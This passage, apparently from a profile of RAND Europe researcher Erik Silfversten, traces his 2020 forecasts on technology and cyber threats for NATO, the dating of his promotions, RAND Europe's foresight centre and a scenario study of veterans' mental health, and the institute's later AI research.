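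Bellasio and Silfversten expected the worst effects to come from combinations of technologies. For example, better sensors, cheap cloud computing and AI could together reveal sensitive facts from data that seem harmless separately. Attackers might also move faster than NATO because they face fewer legal and ethical limits and need less testing. Much of the innovation was happening in countries outside the alliance or in private companies, some of which did not want to work with the military.

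They advised NATO to get better at absorbing new technology by checking whether its procurement was suitable, helping to set legal standards, and making sure it could test new systems properly. They also advised it to look for important technologies earlier, through horizon scanning, scenario planning and games, and to work more closely with companies that do not normally supply armed forces. Finally, they recommended that members build trust, agree on technical terms and standards, and plan together, so that each country could specialise in some technologies and rely on allies for others.

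The advice is sensible but general, as might be expected in an introduction for non-specialist decision-makers. NATO was already following some of it, as the paper acknowledged. RAND Europe also provides horizon scanning, scenario planning and gaming as services, so its researchers had a professional interest in recommending them, although that does not make the recommendation wrong.

### The AI forecasts five years on

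Two later RAND publications offer a partial check on these expectations. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) advised governments on preparing for AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025 they still considered the exact capabilities and timing unknown, but told policymakers to expect malicious use. The 2020 works predicted automation, but focused mainly on faster, more frequent and better-targeted attacks and much less on AI planning a whole operation.

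Sulmeyer (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, arguing that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, mainly because attackers could not assemble enough experts, and that AI agents, which pursue goals with some autonomy, will ease this shortage. Bellasio, Silfversten and their colleagues had recognised in 2020 that AI might make up for missing experts, but listed this as a benefit for defenders. On attackers, they came closest to Sulmeyer's point in warning that cheaper and easier tools would draw more people into cybercrime.

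## From analyst to deputy director and head of foresight

In 2020 Silfversten was a senior analyst who wrote studies for clients. By August 2026 he was deputy director of a research group and head of RAND Europe's foresight centre. His public biographies don't give dates for the promotions in between, so each can only be placed within a range of dates.

He was a senior analyst when the Zcash study came out in 2020, and co-director of the Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies by the time of the NATO chapter later that year. The heading of his older CSaP profile read "Assistant Director" in copies saved on 21 May and 17 November 2025, so he reached that post between 2020 and May 2025. The newer CSaP profile, saved on 12 August 2026, lists him as deputy director.

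The second promotion may have come between those last two dates, but the profiles establish only that he was deputy director by 12 August 2026. The older profile's biography still called him an analyst, a grade he had left by 2020. Since that line was five years out of date, other parts of the page could easily have been months out of date.

He may also have been a research leader at some point, but none of his biographies mentions it.

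His group has probably had at least one other deputy director in recent years. UK Parliament's *James Black*, a record of oral evidence, lists Black, Silfversten's co-author on the Brexit study, as assistant director in April 2023 and as deputy director in August and November 2025. It is unclear whether both men now hold that rank. Parliament's records don't help to date Silfversten's posts, because there is no sign of him among its witnesses and its list of RAND Europe job titles has no names.

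### The research group

The group seems to have changed its name from "Defence and Security" to "Defence, Security and Justice" between November 2025, when Black's title still used the older name, and August 2026, when Silfversten's used the longer one. *Programming Partner*, a Delphi Economic Forum conference page that uses the older name, describes a group of more than 40 researchers under Ruth Harris, its director since 2019. Harris came to RAND Europe after 25 years in the Royal Air Force, with postings in NATO, the Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office. The group's clients included European defence ministries, government security services, the EU and NATO.

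Its field is much wider than cybersecurity, where Silfversten started. Security Delta, a Dutch network of security organisations, lists RAND Europe's security subjects as cybersecurity, technology, defence policy and industry, terrorism, and crime, justice and illicit markets. The list of projects that RAND Europe published in the autumn of 2026 includes studies of how conventional military operations by NATO and Russia could unintentionally lead to nuclear escalation and how cocaine traffickers use the ports of Rotterdam and Le Havre. It also includes an evaluation of a Dutch law that lets merchant ships carry private armed guards. The list does not give staff names or the group behind each project, and nothing public shows which subjects Silfversten oversees as deputy director.

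### The Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies

The foresight centre he heads helps governments, policy organisations and companies prepare for developments they can't predict with confidence, using methods that RAND Europe says it has refined over 30 years. Silfversten had used some of these methods before he ran the centre. The Estonian cybercrime study, for example, combined a scan for new technologies with a table-top exercise.

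The centre also supports other parts of the institute. RAND Europe's Frontiers of Technology Hub, a separate programme on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, describes the centre's staff as partners and says it regularly uses their expertise. The hub's own methods include horizon scanning, trend analysis, technology forecasting, serious games and scenarios.

On 13 October 2025 the institute held a Foresight Forum in London, an afternoon event for a selected group of policymakers, business leaders and academics. RAND Europe (2025) described the background as the weakening of long-accepted rules on trade and security, and the difficulty European states face in paying for both rearmament and ageing populations. Another concern was how to benefit from AI and quantum technology while keeping people and businesses safe. The centre launched a trends report that day, probably the project the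 technology hub lists as "Trends in Focus 2025". The event also opened a series of workshops on methods "from wargaming to super-forecasting". The announcement names no speakers or authors, so Silfversten's part in the forum and the report is unknown.

The two methods it mentions, wargaming and super-forecasting, serve different purposes. In a wargame, players take opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, which can expose a plan that works only if the opponent does nothing clever. A wargame does not measure how likely the events are, which is the aim of super-forecasting. People with a good record of prediction estimate the probability that a precisely defined event will happen by a certain date, and organisers can later check how well they did. This works best on narrow questions with fairly near deadlines. Foresight researchers usually turn to scenarios for questions such as what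 war will look like in 20 years, because there is little hope of a reliable probability.

RAND Europe also offers foresight through a membership network. Its *Resilience and Foresight Forum* page invites strategy chiefs, heads of geopolitical risk and similar staff to join closed-door roundtables, table-top exercises, online briefings after major events and an annual conference. Members use the exercises to find where their own organisation's strategy would struggle in an invented future. Outsiders will see less of what members learn than they would of a commissioned study, and will find it hard to judge the quality of the exercises. The page does not mention Silfversten or specify whether his centre runs the network.

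### Five futures for military mental health

The centre has used scenarios, for example, to study mental health in the British armed forces community. It worked with Combat Stress, a veterans' mental health charity, and the Forces in Mind Trust paid for the study. ThinkTankWeekly's catalogue entry, *Future scenarios for mental health in the UK Armed Forces community* (2026), dates the report to 14 May 2026.

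Charities that treat veterans must decide now on staff, partners and services that will take years to produce results. Future demand depends on things they do not control, including which wars Britain fights and how willing people are to ask for help. A single forecast would probably be wrong, and a charity that built its services around it might be badly prepared for any other outcome.

The researchers therefore began by looking for trends up to 2045 that might affect either the need for support or the treatments available, according to the Centre for Evidence's *Future scenarios for mental health support within the UK Armed Forces Community*. These included changes in warfare, in social attitudes to mental health, and in methods of treatment. The researchers then turned the trends into scenarios, each describing a world in which they had developed in a particular way.

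The finished report describes five futures. Cobseo's *New report explores how Armed Forces mental health needs could shift*, a notice from the Confederation of Service Charities, presents them as a practical tool for testing an organisation's strategy, partnerships and ways of working. A charity can ask how its present plan would fare in each future. Suppose the plan depends on hiring many more therapists. It might do well in a future with plenty of trained staff and fail in one with a severe shortage. Pathfinder International's *New report examines how Armed Forces mental health needs could change* mentions staff shortages among the factors the researchers considered. The charity could then look for a cheap precaution, such as training volunteers for simpler work, that would help in several of the futures and do little harm in the rest.

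The Dutch review had recommended much the same test for cybersecurity policy but did not try it. Here the researchers went further by building the scenarios, but they left the charities to run the test.

Scenarios show which futures a plan would survive but not how likely each future is, so a small organisation can't use them to decide how much money to spend on preparing for any one of them. The scenarios also depend heavily on the choice of trends, and a development that nobody thought of in 2026 will be missing from all five. The fairest test of the exercise is whether it helps charities make better decisions, and it is too early to know.

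These notices credit this work to the Centre for Futures and Foresight Studies, but none of them names Silfversten. He may have directed it, reviewed it or only headed the centre that produced it.

### Two lists of clients

The two Cambridge profiles also differ on whom he has worked for.

| Client | Older profile | Newer profile | Known public study with his name on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | Yes | Yes | None |
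| Dutch Ministry of Defence | Yes | No | None |
| US National Intelligence Council | Yes | No | None |
| European Defence Agency | Yes | Yes | None |
| European Commission | No | Yes | Cybercrime study for Estonia, 2020 |
| NATO | Yes | Yes | Book chapter, 2020, apparently not commissioned |

Both profiles give these clients as examples, so a client's absence from one list does not mean that he never worked for it or has stopped. The older list comes from the biography that calls him an analyst, which was probably written before 2020. That would explain why it omits the Commission, which hired RAND Europe for the Estonian study only in May 2019. It would also mean that his work for the Dutch defence ministry and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the American government, dates from his earlier years at the institute.

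Only the Commission has a clear match. His two Dutch cybersecurity reports were for the justice ministry, not the defence ministry, and the US funding for the Brexit study came through the Department of Defense, not the National Intelligence Council.

Some of RAND Europe's defence work is classified, so these gaps are not suspicious. But for four of the six clients, his profile is the only source readers have, and it doesn't show whether he led a large project or wrote a few pages of one.

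The newer profile also includes a bolder claim, that his work "has shaped policy and capability decisions". Because this concerns the effect of his work, it is much harder to show than the older profile's claim that he had provided analysis "in support of senior decision makers". The best-documented case of such influence is the Dutch review, which a minister praised and used to support measures that were mostly under way already. He may have had more influence on work that nobody outside government has seen.

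### AI research at RAND Europe since 2020

Silfversten's known public work on AI is in the cybercrime study and the NATO chapter, both from 2020. No later publication, talk or interview by him on the subject is known. RAND Europe has since published a good deal on AI, some of it close to his earlier interests, but his job there doesn't show that he contributed to it.

The most obvious candidate is *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government of how military uses of AI might affect whole states and the relations between them. Silfversten is not one of its eleven authors. RAND's web page names only ten, followed by "et al.", but the full citation gives the eleventh as Ondrej Palicka.

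The Ministry of Defence's AI unit and the Foreign Office commissioned *Strategic competition in the age of AI* in March 2024 as a quick first look at the subject. According to RAND Europe's project page, the team had one month. In that time it chose about 200 sources from a list of 1,500, interviewed more than 50 people in government, industry and research, and drew on seven outside workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries.

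The researchers thought that discussion of military AI concentrated too much on battlefield effects and a few well-known issues, such as autonomous weapons. They were more worried about deepfakes misleading leaders in a crisis, and about armed groups gaining abilities that only states used to have, possibly including biological weapons. AI might also favour attackers over defenders, make conflicts escalate faster and weaken nuclear deterrence. They also considered the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work, because its dangers could be catastrophic.

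They advised governments to adopt military AI responsibly, keep it away from terrorists and hostile states where possible, and help write international rules for it. One of their main findings was how uncertain all this was, and they expected to revise their priorities as evidence improved. That caution seems right for a study done in a month. The warning about deepfakes resembles one that Bellasio and Silfversten had given NATO four years earlier, but the similarity isn't evidence that Silfversten took part in the study.

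The same caution applies to RAND Europe's other AI research. The technology hub's page lists Sana Zakaria and Salil Gunashekar as its leaders. The hub's publications include a June 2026 report that compares AI agents with people at offensive cyber operations. According to its title, the agents put such operations "within reach of novices". The hub's page does not list the report's authors.

Other recent RAND Europe projects also cover three subjects that Silfversten wrote about in 2019 and 2020. RAND Europe has examined how adversarial attacks on AI systems might affect stability between states, and how companies that use AI in their supply chains can come to depend on suppliers they do not know about. With the UK's AI Security Institute, it is developing a way to monitor how the spread of AI affects the resilience of critical infrastructure. Silfversten may well advise on such projects now,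 but the project list does not show who works on them.
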